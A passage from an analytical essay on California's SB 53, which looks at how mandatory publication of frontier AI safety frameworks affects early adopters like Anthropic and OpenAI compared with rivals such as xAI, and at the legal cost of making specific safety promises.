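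The law could still help careful leaders against careless ones. Anthropic argued that a common rule would stop competitors from gaining by doing less. SB 53 does this for publication, because large developers must now publish their frameworks, but only weakly for safety, because it sets no minimum standard. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, xAI's framework scored less than half as high as Anthropic's, and the law does not require xAI to close the gap. Codification may also have removed one of the early adopters' advantages. When few companies had a framework, publishing one was a sign of care. Now that every large developer must publish one, customers and officials have to read the documents to tell the developers apart.

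### The price of a detailed framework

Early adopters tended to make more specific promises, which are easier to enforce. In California, a company that promised uplift trials but skipped them before five releases in a year could face penalties of up to $5 million, while a rival that had promised only to consider such trials would probably owe nothing.

A penalty of a few million dollars would matter little to Anthropic or OpenAI. A public finding that either company broke its own safety rules would matter more, and could become evidence in other cases, as OpenAI's statements about its testing have in California's lawsuit. Both early adopters reduce their legal risk by keeping their most ambitious promises in voluntary policies, but those promises then have about the same legal force as they did before the laws passed.
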